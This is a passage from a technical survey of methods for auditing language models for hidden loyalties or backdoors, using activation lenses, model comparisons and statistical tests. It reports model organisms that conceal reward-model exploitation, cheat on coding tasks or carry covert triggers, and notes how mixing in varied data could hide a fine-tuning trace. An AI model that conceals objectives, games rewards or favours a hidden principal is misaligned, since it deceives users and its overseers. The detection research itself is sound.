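The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer represents things along the same axes as the final layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model but much less true in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens began to give useful readings about 60% of the way through the layers. One test question has the answer "red", which the model reaches by first working out that the question concerns Mars. For this question, the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the earlier layers.

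If the auditor has recorded activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, only those from the three-quarter point are likely to suit the logit lens. Recording even later doesn't help, because in the last few layers the readings turn into predictions of the next word.

The lens also returns only single tokens, and many words and names consist of several. Gurnee and colleagues found that "blackmail" appeared as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". In an audit, the word that would explain a change may itself be a name. If the suspect model now associates a charity with the politician who secretly controls it, the list may contain only the first syllable of his surname.

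### The tuned lens and Patchscope

The *tuned lens* tries to correct the mismatch between layers. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $b$ so that reading $Ah+b$ instead of $h$ gives a prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

That goal is a poor fit for an audit. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens showed the answer, "red", from about 38% of the way through the model, and this displaced the intermediate step, Mars. The tuned lens was worse than the ordinary logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. In the early layers, its matrix hardly changed the activations, and its better predictions came almost entirely from the constant $b$. If an auditor adds the same constant to both models' activations, most of its effect cancels when she subtracts one model's readings from the other's. The tuned lens would therefore probably help her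 least in the early layers, where the logit lens is weakest.

*Patchscope*, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to decode an activation. The auditor runs the model on a prompt that repeats words, such as "apple → apple, chair → chair, ?", and replaces the activation at the last token with the one she wants to decode. The model then tends to continue with a word for whatever the inserted activation represents. Because the remaining layers process the inserted activation as they would any other, Patchscope doesn't assume that all layers use the same axes. The model can also generate several tokens, which helps with long names.

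To decode the difference between two models' representations of a name, the auditor has to choose how much to scale it before inserting it, and the decoded words can depend on this choice. She also has to choose which model does the decoding. If each model decodes its own activation, the words may differ because of the later layers, even if both models represent the name the same way. Decoding both activations with the reference model avoids this.

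### Whether the Jacobian lens improves on them

Gurnee and colleagues propose another correction, the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ would change the final-layer activation at the same position and every later position $j$. They then average over positions and over 1,000 samples of text:

$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{texts},\ i,\ j\ge i}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}\right].$$

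The Jacobian lens decodes $J_\ell h$, while the logit lens decodes $h$ directly. The Jacobian lens shows which words an activation tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The tuned lens is instead fitted to the model's prediction in each context.

The Jacobian lens ranked the correct concept higher than the other lenses did on all six kinds of prompt that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two kinds and substantial on four. It began to find such concepts about 38% of the way through the layers. On questions with several steps, removing the direction it assigned to the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. It outperformed both lenses with as few as ten text samples.

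In its developers' own tests on Claude models, the new lens improved on the logit and tuned lenses. These tests do not settle whether it is better than Patchscope. Gurnee and colleagues regard methods that produce free text as complementary to the lens, since they can express longer ideas but take more compute and sometimes describe things that have no basis in the activation.

The most relevant result for an audit comes from a model organism with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues read the activation at the start of its answers. "Reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring tokens even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in a baseline model without the objective,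 and the logit lens did not reveal either one. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have found them among words such as "assistant" and "chat", and would have needed the baseline to see that they were unusual.

For another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the lens returned words such as "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary coding requests but not on other requests. A loyalty that concerns only government contracts might similarly be detectable only in sentences about contracts.

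Harmless training can change the words too. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the assistant Anthropic made from it, using a message from someone who reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. Partway through the message, the assistant's top words included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's included "pain" and "feels". If an auditor compares a chat model with its base model, a militia's name might gain "dangerous" just because chat training taught the model to assess what users write. Subtracting the common shift would not remove "dangerous", because a bakery's name does not gain it, which is another reason to avoid a distant reference.

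### Names and changes that single words cannot express

For words and names longer than one token, Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens*. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word without containing it, then averaged the activations at the end of the passages. Adjusting this average to separate the word from about 12,700 others gave them a direction for the word. When they swapped the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. An auditor could build such directions for the actors on her list and check whether a charity's representation has moved towards a particular politician's. Each direction takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the template lens shares some of the tuned lens's tendency to jump to the answer.

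Other changes may not correspond to any word or name. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained encourage a politician's extreme supporters to act, and no common word means that. Even when a suitable word exists, the model can represent a property without the word ranking high on the Jacobian lens's list. In one test, a past-tense sentence raised a tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the list.

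Gurnee and colleagues also estimated how much of a concept's representation can be put into words with their lens. They recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, which is close to how an auditor would prepare an entity vector. They then approximated the result with up to 16 of the lens's word directions. This approximation captured 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The readable part therefore strongly affects what the model says when asked, but a loyalty that affects decisions without affecting descriptions could lie mostly in the remaining 93% to 94%. An unchanged list of words would be weak evidence against such a loyalty.

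### The Activation Difference Lens

The strongest evidence that words can reveal what a model's fine-tuning was about comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues. Their method, the *Activation Difference Lens*, uses no list of names. They run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model and its fine-tuned successor, take the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences separately for each position.

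They decode each average difference with the logit lens and Patchscope, using a language model to choose the scale for Patchscope. They also use the differences for *steering*, adding a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes. One model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

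They tested 33 model organisms, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats only from number sequences produced by another model with that preference. At the position with the highest share, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the kind of organism and the model. The share was lower with the logit lens.

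To test whether these clues help an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. They gave the agent no hints about the subject but let it send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. Agents without the clues instead received ordinary answers to the 20 prompts that the researchers used for steering. Another language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5.

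| Agent | Prompts it could send | Identified the broad objective (grade 2 or higher) | Identified specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the clues did better with no prompts than the other agent did with 50. The last column is probably more relevant to an auditor, because knowing that a model's training concerned politics is much less useful than knowing which politician it concerned. None of the 33 models had a secret loyalty. The cat-loving model comes closest, since it had acquired a preference for something its training data never mentioned. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" on unrelated text, and the agent identified the preference without sending any prompts. But this is only one model, and nobody had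 tried to hide its preference.

Minder and colleagues suggest that training on a single theme leaves such a clear trace because a model can predict the documents slightly better by representing their shared subject all the time. To test this, they took the average difference between the two models' activations and replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better. The third, a Gemma model, predicted web text slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

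This would also explain why mixing in unrelated text weakens the signal. Researchers mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with different amounts of web text. Adding 4,000 web texts reduced the signal considerably. With 40,000, no agent achieved an average grade above 2, and with 80,000, steering with the difference had almost no effect. In the smallest Llama model, the signal largely disappeared with 4,000 added texts, but that model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less learning, so an attacker could hide most of the signal with little loss of learning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no readable signal.

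### A bias on all text and a change at one name

The Activation Difference Lens detects a change that appears everywhere, while the comparison of names looks for a change that appears at one name. A single audit can contain both, as in this invented example:

| Token | Change in logit at the average name | Change in logit at "Acme" |
|---|---|---|
| "Acme" | +2.0 | +2.1 |
| "trusted" | +0.2 | +1.1 |

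The token "Acme" has gained about equally at every name, which suggests that much of the later training was about Acme. The token "trusted" has gained mainly at Acme's own name, which suggests that the model's view of the company has changed. Subtracting the shift common to all names leaves 0.1 for "Acme" and 0.9 for "trusted", so it removes the evidence that the training was about Acme.

The auditor should therefore decode the common shift separately before she discards it. The decoded words may reveal a principal who is not on her list, which comparing names cannot do. But a company that fine-tunes a support assistant on Acme's manuals would produce the same first row even if the model had no loyalty. Minder and colleagues also found that the trace is generally weaker later in a text, so an auditor looking for it should include the first few tokens, even though she avoids them when she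 reads names.

If an attacker mixes a small amount of loyalty training into a large and varied dataset, the common shift will probably contain little trace of it. The change at the principal's name might remain, because the model still has to treat the principal differently when he is mentioned. The mixing experiments did not test this, because they measured only averages over unrelated text.

### Autoencoders for naming the change

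A sparse autoencoder can also describe what has changed, without relying on the vocabulary. The auditor can train one on activation differences from a large amount of ordinary text to break each difference into a few features. One feature might capture a new chat format and another a more cautious tone about medicine. She reads the texts where a feature is strongest to work out what it means, then checks which names have an unusual amount of it.

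Researchers have also adapted autoencoders to compare models in other ways. As Minder and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work, a *crosscoder* learns one set of features from both models, so researchers can look for features that only one model uses. Later work found methodological problems with crosscoders and proposed improvements. Another approach trains an autoencoder on the original model, continues training it on the fine-tuned one, and tracks how the features change.

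These methods could express a change that no single word describes, but training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and someone has to interpret every feature. The autoencoder also may not learn a feature for a change that affects one name among thousands, because such a rare change adds very little to the average error it minimises. The auditor could include many sentences about each candidate in the training text, but 5,000 names are still a small and unusual sample of what the model represents.

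## Picking one entity out of thousands

Distances, valence probes and lenses each give the auditor a score for every name on her list, but these scores have no natural cut-off above which a name becomes suspicious. An adjusted shift of length 0.9 could be unusually large in one pair of models and ordinary in another where the later training was longer. She therefore compares each name's score with the scores of all the other names in the same two models.

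### The robust z-score

The usual way to express how far a value lies from the rest is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Extreme values distort both of these, and extreme values are what the auditor is looking for. She can use the median instead of the mean, and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD) instead of the standard deviation. To compute the MAD, she takes the distance of every score from the median, ignoring the sign, and finds the median of those distances. The *robust z-score* of a name $e$ with score $x(e)$ is

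$$z(e)=\frac{x(e)-\text{median}}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}} .$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1.4826 (1 divided by 0.6745) gives the standard deviation. Some published backdoor detectors use the same score.

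In the running example, the invented company had an adjusted shift of length 0.90. Suppose the list has 5,000 names, the median length is 0.30 and the MAD is 0.10. The company's robust z-score is then $0.60/0.148$, or about 4.05.

One extreme name among 5,000 hardly affects the mean or the standard deviation, so an ordinary z-score would be nearly the same as the robust one here. The two differ more when there are more extreme values. If 100 company names end in a full stop, and a huge coordinate at the full stop gives each of them a score of 3, the standard deviation rises from 0.15 to about 0.41. The invented company's ordinary z-score then falls to 1.3, while its robust z-score falls only to 3.9.

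Small groups cause a similar problem. In a group of ten names, no ordinary z-score can exceed 2.85, however far a name has moved, because that name's own movement inflates the standard deviation. The median and the MAD stay usable as long as fewer than half the values are extreme.

### Why thousands of names need a higher threshold

If innocent names' scores follow a normal distribution, an average of only 0.13 out of 5,000 would reach 4.05 by chance, so about one clean model in eight would have such a name. A threshold of 2, common for a single test, would flag about 114 innocent names. Some name must also rank first even in a clean model, and its score would typically be about 3.6.

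The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of flagging any innocent name at 5%, the auditor allows each name a chance of 0.05/5,000, or 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4.26. The invented company ranks first among the 5,000 names, but its score is below this threshold.

Failing the test matters less if the auditor only wants to know where to look next, because she can run behavioural tests on the top 20 names whether or not any of them passes a threshold. She needs the threshold when she has to say whether the comparison alone is evidence of anything.

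A less strict approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged names that are innocent. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. The auditor converts each score into a p-value, the probability that an innocent name would score at least as high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. She then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{qk}{N},$$

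where $N$ is the number of names and $q$ is the false discovery rate she accepts, and flags the first $k$ names.

With $q=0.10$, a single name needs a p-value of at most 0.00002. The company's p-value is about 0.000026, so it narrowly fails again. But if four other names had scores of at least 3.72, all five would pass, because the fifth p-value only has to be below 0.0001. The procedure helps most when a model has several principals, or when a loyalty has also moved names close to the principal. When only one name stands out, the procedure is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction with an error rate of $q$.

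Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, explains the idea with a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where chance alone would put about 2.7, so roughly one in six of them is probably a false alarm. This reasoning works well when many cases have scores in the same range. An auditor with a single high score has one observed name to compare with 0.13 expected by chance, which is much weaker evidence.

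Efron also shows how to take prior suspicion into account. Suppose 90% of genes have no effect, and one gene's score gives it a 40% chance of being a false alarm. If the investigators had good reason beforehand to give that gene even odds of having an effect, the chance falls to 7%. Similarly, an auditor could set a lower score threshold for an executive who controlled the training run than for a retired footballer. She would have to write down her prior probability for each person before seeing any scores.

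### When the scores are not normally distributed

The figures so far are based on a normal distribution of innocent scores. This cannot be exactly right, because the scores are lengths, which cannot be negative, and a normal distribution with the example's median and MAD would make about 2% of them negative. Harmless training is also likely to move a few names very far, which gives the distribution a longer right tail. The next table compares three distributions, each with a median of 0.30 and a MAD of 0.10.

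| Distribution of innocent scores | Innocent names expected at 0.90 or above, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13 |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom (symmetric, with heavier tails) | 18 |
| Lognormal (with a long right tail) | 78 |

The company's robust z-score is 4.05 in all three cases because the median and the MAD depend on the middle of the list and barely on its tails. The auditor should therefore plot the scores. The company is probably the end of a smooth tail if the next-highest names are at 0.88 and 0.86, but it is harder to dismiss if the next-highest name is at 0.60.

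The *null distribution* is the distribution of scores in cases with no effect. Statisticians traditionally derive it from theory. In *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, Efron (2004) argued that with hundreds or thousands of tests, they can instead estimate it from the data by fitting a normal curve to the central peak of the scores. He called the result the *empirical null*.

One of his examples tests whether particular HIV drugs cause mutations at specific sites in the virus, which gives 444 combinations of drug and site. In theory, the scores of combinations with no effect should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The central peak of the observed scores had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Using these values instead raised the estimated false discovery rate for combinations with scores near −3 from about 10% to 61%.

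The choice between the theoretical and the empirical null can change a study's conclusion. In a comparison of two types of breast cancer, the theoretical null gave 107 gene discoveries and the empirical null gave none. In a small HIV study, switching from the theoretical to the empirical null raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

The robust z-score already follows this approach, because its centre and width come from the names on the list. An auditor could instead compare each name's shift with its own variation from sentence to sentence, as *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) proposes for changes in the meaning of words. That would test whether a name has moved at all. Later training moves nearly every name a little, so with enough sentences the auditor would flag almost the entire list. Efron likewise explains that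 as the information per test grows, testing against the theoretical null eventually flags every case with even a tiny effect, while testing against the empirical null still flags only the unusually large ones.

He also warns against estimating the null's width from simple quantiles, because real effects can inflate them. For the drug data, a quantile-based estimate gave 1.47 instead of 1.20. The MAD has a similar weakness. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) reports 102 discoveries in a protein dataset using a null based on the MAD, and 200 to 240 using nulls fitted by Efron's method. A few principals among 5,000 names cannot widen the MAD noticeably, but a loyalty to a tenth of the list could.

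That paper also uses *negative controls*, cases known in advance to have no effect. Only two of its procedures produced p-values with roughly the right distribution, and one of them fitted Efron's null to the negative controls. An auditor could use long-dead politicians and defunct companies as negative controls. But they appear less in recent news, so harmless training may move them less than it moves living people, in which case she would underestimate the ordinary spread.

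Efron's method doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. As *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) points out, it assumes that the null is normal and estimates only its centre and width.

*Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that small errors in these estimates matter too. If the MAD in the example were 0.09 instead of 0.10, the company's robust z-score would be 4.50, enough to pass the Bonferroni test. The standard error of the MAD is less than 2% with 5,000 normally distributed scores, but about 16% with a comparison group of 50 names.

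### Fame, name length and category

Researchers who study how words change meaning have faced a similar statistical problem. Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, trained word vectors on books from successive five-year periods between 1900 and 2005 and measured how far each word had moved from its starting position. They then subtracted the vocabulary's average movement in that period and divided by the spread of those movements. A word counted as changed only if its score exceeded a threshold, typically 1.75. They also shuffled the order of each word's scores across the periods, usually 1,000 times, to see how often a jump that large would appear by chance.

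The method found real changes, such as "tape" coming to mean a cassette. But Kulkarni and colleagues report no correction for the number of words tested. If the scores were normally distributed, about 2,000 of their 50,000 words would exceed 1.75 in any one period by chance, and the shuffling test would have to remove them.

An auditor with only one pair of models has no time series to shuffle. But if the developer kept a series of checkpoints, the auditor could compute each name's score at each one and look for a sudden jump. She could then use the date of the jump to identify which training data to examine and who had access at the time.

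In such measurements, noise can look like a change in meaning. Earlier studies had reported that frequent words change their meaning more slowly than rare ones. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, repeated the analysis on a century of English fiction and on a shuffled copy, in which every "decade" contained text from all the decades. No word could have changed its meaning between the shuffled decades, yet the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.747, compared with −0.748 in the real data. Frequency explained 56% of the variation in apparent change in the shuffled copy and 67% in the real data. The greater apparent change in rare words was largely due to noise in their vectors.

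These were word vectors built from counts of neighbouring words, and there seems to be no comparable test for names in large language models. But there is a similar risk that obscure names or names with many tokens could score high for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The auditor can use the same principle to run a check that takes little compute. She computes entity vectors from the reference model twice, using a different set of sentences each time, and subtracts one set of vectors from the other. The model is the same, so any apparent shift comes from the sentences. If these false shifts are larger for obscure names, the comparison between the two versions needs a correction.

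One way to correct is regression. The auditor fits

$$x(e)=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln(\text{page views})+\beta_2(\text{number of tokens})+\gamma_{\text{category}}+r(e)$$

to the whole list, where $\gamma$ is a separate constant for each category, such as companies or heads of government. The residual $r(e)$ is the part of the score that these properties don't explain, and she computes the robust z-scores from the residuals. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which gives extreme names a lot of influence, so minimising absolute errors is safer. Obscure names may also vary more, in which case she has to estimate the spread separately for different levels of fame.

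The other way is to compare each name with a matched group. This makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship, but it needs enough similar names. The result can change a lot in either direction:

| Invented name | Score | Robust z-score in the whole list | Median and MAD of its matched group | Robust z-score in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.90 | 4.05 | 0.50 and 0.12 | 2.2 |
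| A finance minister | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.25 and 0.05 | 4.7 |

The company looks much less unusual when compared with other obscure companies with long names. The minister was one of more than a hundred names in the whole list above a threshold of 2, but the minister's representation moved much further than those of other finance ministers.

Page views from the period between the two checkpoints are also worth including, since they partly capture who was in the news while the developer collected new training data. The auditor shouldn't correct for anything the loyalty could have changed, such as how favourably the suspect model describes an actor, because doing so would remove the evidence she is looking for.

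### Related names, several principals and whole classes

The representations of related names tend to shift together, so the 5,000 scores are not independent. High scores for thirty ministers from one government may have a single cause, such as a batch of news articles. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when scores are correlated, although it can be stricter than necessary. Methods that depend on the spread of the scores become less predictable.

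Efron demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated studies of 3,000 cases each. In each study, 2,700 of the cases had no effect, but their scores were correlated. He set the false discovery rate to 10%, and the actual share of false discoveries averaged 9%. It was only 3% in the 5% of simulations where the scores were least spread out, and 29% in the 5% where they were most spread out. The error rate was therefore about right on average but could be far off in a single dataset. The auditor can see how wide the distribution is in her own data, so she can at least tell when the scores are more spread out than the theory behind her threshold assumes.

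Several principals scattered over a long list do not seriously distort the median and the MAD, but they can hide one another in a small matched group, especially if they make up half of it. A loyalty can also spread to politicians who resemble the principal, as happened in Lamerton and Roger's ablated model. The auditor should compare the matched group's scores with the whole list before relying on comparisons within the group.

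If the model is loyal to a whole class, such as one political party, no single member may stand out. She can then average the robust z-scores of all the members. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the average over $m$ members has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}} .$$

Suppose a party has 15 members on the list with an average score of 0.84. If their scores are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.26, so the average is 3.3 standard deviations above zero. If the scores have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 0.50, and the average is 1.7 standard deviations above zero, which is unremarkable.

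Efron's paper contains a real case with almost the same numbers. A set of 15 genes related to immune cells had an average score of 0.842. The p-value was 0.002 when this set was compared with random sets of 15 genes, but 0.048 when the patients were shuffled, which preserves the correlations between genes. An auditor should similarly compare a party with other real parties, not with 15 names drawn at random. She also has to define the classes before she sees the scores, because anyone can assemble a high-scoring group afterwards.

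Correcting for category makes the loyalty harder to find here. If the regression has a separate constant for each party, that constant absorbs most of any shift the party's members share. She should therefore check the constants for outliers before discarding them. The comparison may also miss a very broad loyalty, such as one to governments in general. If governments make up more than half of the list, the median shifts with them, and the companies and charities look unusual instead.

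### Combining distance, valence and words

A name that stands out on distance, valence and the word list looks more suspicious than one that stands out only on distance. But all three scores measure the same shift, so a large shift alone will often make a name score high on all of them.

Suppose a name has a z-score of 3 on each of three measures. If the measures were independent, the auditor could add the scores and divide by $\sqrt3$, which gives 5.2. A normal distribution would produce a score that high about once in 10 million names. But if each pair of measures has a correlation of 0.7, the sum has a standard deviation of 2.7 instead of 1.7, and the combined score is 3.4. In a list of 5,000 names, about two would score that high by chance.

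She can avoid this mistake without estimating the correlations by adding the three scores for every name on the list and computing a new robust z-score from the 5,000 sums. If the measures are positively correlated, the sums are more spread out, which lowers the final score.

Separating the valence change from the rest of the shift can also help. The company's adjusted shift had a length of 0.90, with a component of 0.72 along the valence direction. By Pythagoras, the remaining part has a length of $\sqrt{0.90^2-0.72^2}=0.54$. If she scores 0.72 and 0.54 separately, she no longer counts the valence change again as distance. The two parts can still be correlated across names, because some names move further in every direction.

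Using several layers and measures also increases the number of tests. Three layers and four measures give twelve rankings, or 60,000 tests. The Bonferroni z-score threshold is then about 4.8, which is too strict because the rankings overlap. The auditor could choose one main score in advance and use the others only to describe the names found with it. She could also take each name's highest z-score across the twelve rankings and compare these maximums.

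### Whether innocent training would produce the same name

The measurements so far compare entities within one pair of models. They can show that the company's representation moved unusually far compared with those of other names, but not whether harmless training would have moved it just as far. To find that out, the auditor needs to know how much each name's score varies between training runs. She can measure this by fine-tuning several copies of the reference model on harmless data and scoring the same names in each copy.

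A treatment may appear to affect a gene in one study because the two groups of patients happened to differ. Efron similarly counts that difference as noise if it would change or disappear when the study was repeated, even though it was really present in the first dataset. Likewise, the order of the training examples may have accidentally shifted the suspect model's representation of a name. Testing more sentences would confirm the shift but not show whether it was accidental, because every sentence runs through the same two models.

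The following invented results show how the two kinds of spread can disagree.

| Invented name | Robust z-score in the suspect | Robust z-scores in five innocent runs |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 4.05 | −0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 1.1, −0.9 |
| A newly elected mayor | 4.3 | 3.9, 4.6, 4.1, 3.7, 4.4 |
| A central bank | 1.9 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.0, −0.2 |

The mayor has the highest score in the suspect model, but her representation moves just as far whenever the model is trained on recent news. The central bank's representation has moved much further than it does in innocent runs, but it still ranks too low in the suspect model to stand out. Only the company both ranks high in the suspect model and has moved unusually far compared with innocent runs.

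The auditor chose the company for its high score, so there is still a selection effect. The top name of 5,000 will often look extreme compared with its own history. A fairer test compares the highest score of any name in the suspect with the highest score in each innocent run. This accounts for heavy tails, correlated names and the number of comparisons without assuming a normal distribution. If none of 19 innocent runs has a top score as high as the suspect's, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%.

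In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) uses both ideas to study changes in a model's general behaviour. He fine-tuned two models on harmful answers to medical questions and compared them with copies fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, much like the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained for their backdoored models. He also repeated some of the training with a different random seed. When he measures the models' activations, he uses the difference between two such runs as the noise floor and doesn't count smaller changes as meaningful. These measurements concern traits averaged over many prompts. Single names may vary more between runs, and two runs are too few to show how much.

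An auditor without the suspect model's training data cannot match her innocent runs to it this closely. If those runs leave out a subject that the suspect's legitimate training covered, names connected with that subject will look unusual even if nobody favoured them. A sample of the real training data from the developer would help. If she can't get one, she can compare pairs of checkpoints from before the suspected tampering to see how far each name normally moves between versions. This requires no extra training, but it works only if the developer trained the earlier versions in a similar way.

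## Experiments that test parts of the method

No one seems to have published an experiment in which researchers made a model loyal to one actor and then searched for that actor by comparing representations of thousands of names. Researchers have, however, checked lists of names for unusual effects on a model's output, ranked hundreds of topics by how differently two models represent them, and used differences in weights and next-word scores to uncover hidden behaviours. They have also audited models that covertly favour a named person, country or religion, but without comparing activations.

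### Checking a list of names by a model's outputs

The idea of finding a favoured name by working through a list is older than today's chatbots. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, studied models that summarise, translate or generate text. They showed that an attacker can train a summariser to write normal summaries of most articles but favourable ones whenever an article mentions a chosen person or company, which they call *spin*. A spun summary still fits its article, so an auditor cannot detect the attack by searching for a fixed phrase. The attack raised the models' scores on the attacker's goal, such as positive sentiment, by 20% to 30%, while standard measures of summary and translation quality stayed high.

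They also propose a defence in which the defender supplies a list of candidate triggers, such as names, and checks whether the model changes the slant of its output when the text contains one of them. This requires no access to the model's internals and works for any kind of spin the attacker chooses.

Like the comparison of names, this defence turns an open-ended search into a search through a list. But it uses outputs rather than activations, and it has no clean reference to separate tampering from leanings the model already had. It also suits a trigger that is just a name. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models needs other conditions besides the name, so an output test would have to recreate them for every name on the list.

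### Ranking topics by the difference in activations

The closest existing experiment ranks groups of prompts instead of names. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model they assume to be clean. They don't subtract one from the other straight away. They first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts, which gives them a *matched reference*. Then they run new prompts through both models and add up the cosine distances over the layers:

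$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big[1-\cos\big(h^{R}_\ell(x),\,h^{S}_\ell(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $h^{R}_\ell(x)$ and $h^{S}_\ell(x)$ are the activations of the matched reference and the suspect at the last token of prompt $x$. If the suspect has a hidden behaviour that the ordinary prompts never trigger, the reference could not have learned it, and the two models should differ on prompts related to it.

The matching has a similar purpose to subtracting the common shift, but it can also account for changes that differ between prompts, if the ordinary prompts are varied enough to reveal them.

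Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, without being told that any model had a backdoor. The researchers averaged the scores in each group and converted each average to a z-score, using the ordinary mean and standard deviation.

One suspect was a Qwen2.5 model that answers with a quotation from Lord Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but responds normally when a user only mentions the books. The group of prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession still had a z-score of 6.06 and ranked first of the 518 groups. An auditor could therefore have found the topic without triggering the behaviour. This is encouraging for the comparison of names, which also relies on neutral sentences that may not activate the loyalty.

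Other groups stood out less clearly. Haselhorst and colleagues mark a group as notable if its z-score is above 1.645, the cutoff for the top 5% of a normal distribution. If the scores followed that distribution, about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed the cutoff by chance. The next table gives the number of groups expected by chance at or above each score.

| Hidden behaviour | Group of prompts | z-score | Groups expected by chance |
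|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter as a topic | 6.06 | Under 0.001 |
| The same | Obsession with some fictional franchise | 2.74 | 1.6 |
| Makes romantic advances to users in distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.77 | Under 0.001 |
| Favours redistribution when a user claims a federal job and asks about policy | Education policy | 3.14 | 0.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to a loyalty with several conditions. The model's political slant appears only when both conditions hold, and prompts that met just one scored only slightly higher than the most extreme of 518 innocent groups typically would. If a loyalty requires both a certain principal and a certain situation, the principal's name alone may also produce a weak signal.

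Some of the Harry Potter result could also come from the suspect's exposure to harmless prompts about Harry Potter, which the experiment does not rule out. The suspect had probably seen many such prompts, because Haselhorst and colleagues made the backdoor precise by training the model partly on prompts that resemble the trigger, paired with ordinary answers. A control model trained on the same prompts with only ordinary answers would show how much of the difference this exposure explains. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with another suspect, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts that disclose how an automated grader works ranked first for this model, but nearly all of its later training concerned graded tasks, so the ranking may reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat.

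Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for signs of censorship in two models they had not altered, Qwen2.5 and an early DeepSeek model. Politically sensitive Chinese topics had a z-score of 5.01 for Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 for DeepSeek. An appendix instead gives 3.60 for the Qwen2.5 group, which is below the threshold of about 3.73 set by a Bonferroni correction for 518 groups. The Qwen2.5 test compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In the same test on a Llama 2 pair, the sensitive topics scored below average, so not all instruction tuning produces the effect. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that such a comparison cannot show whether anyone intended the change.

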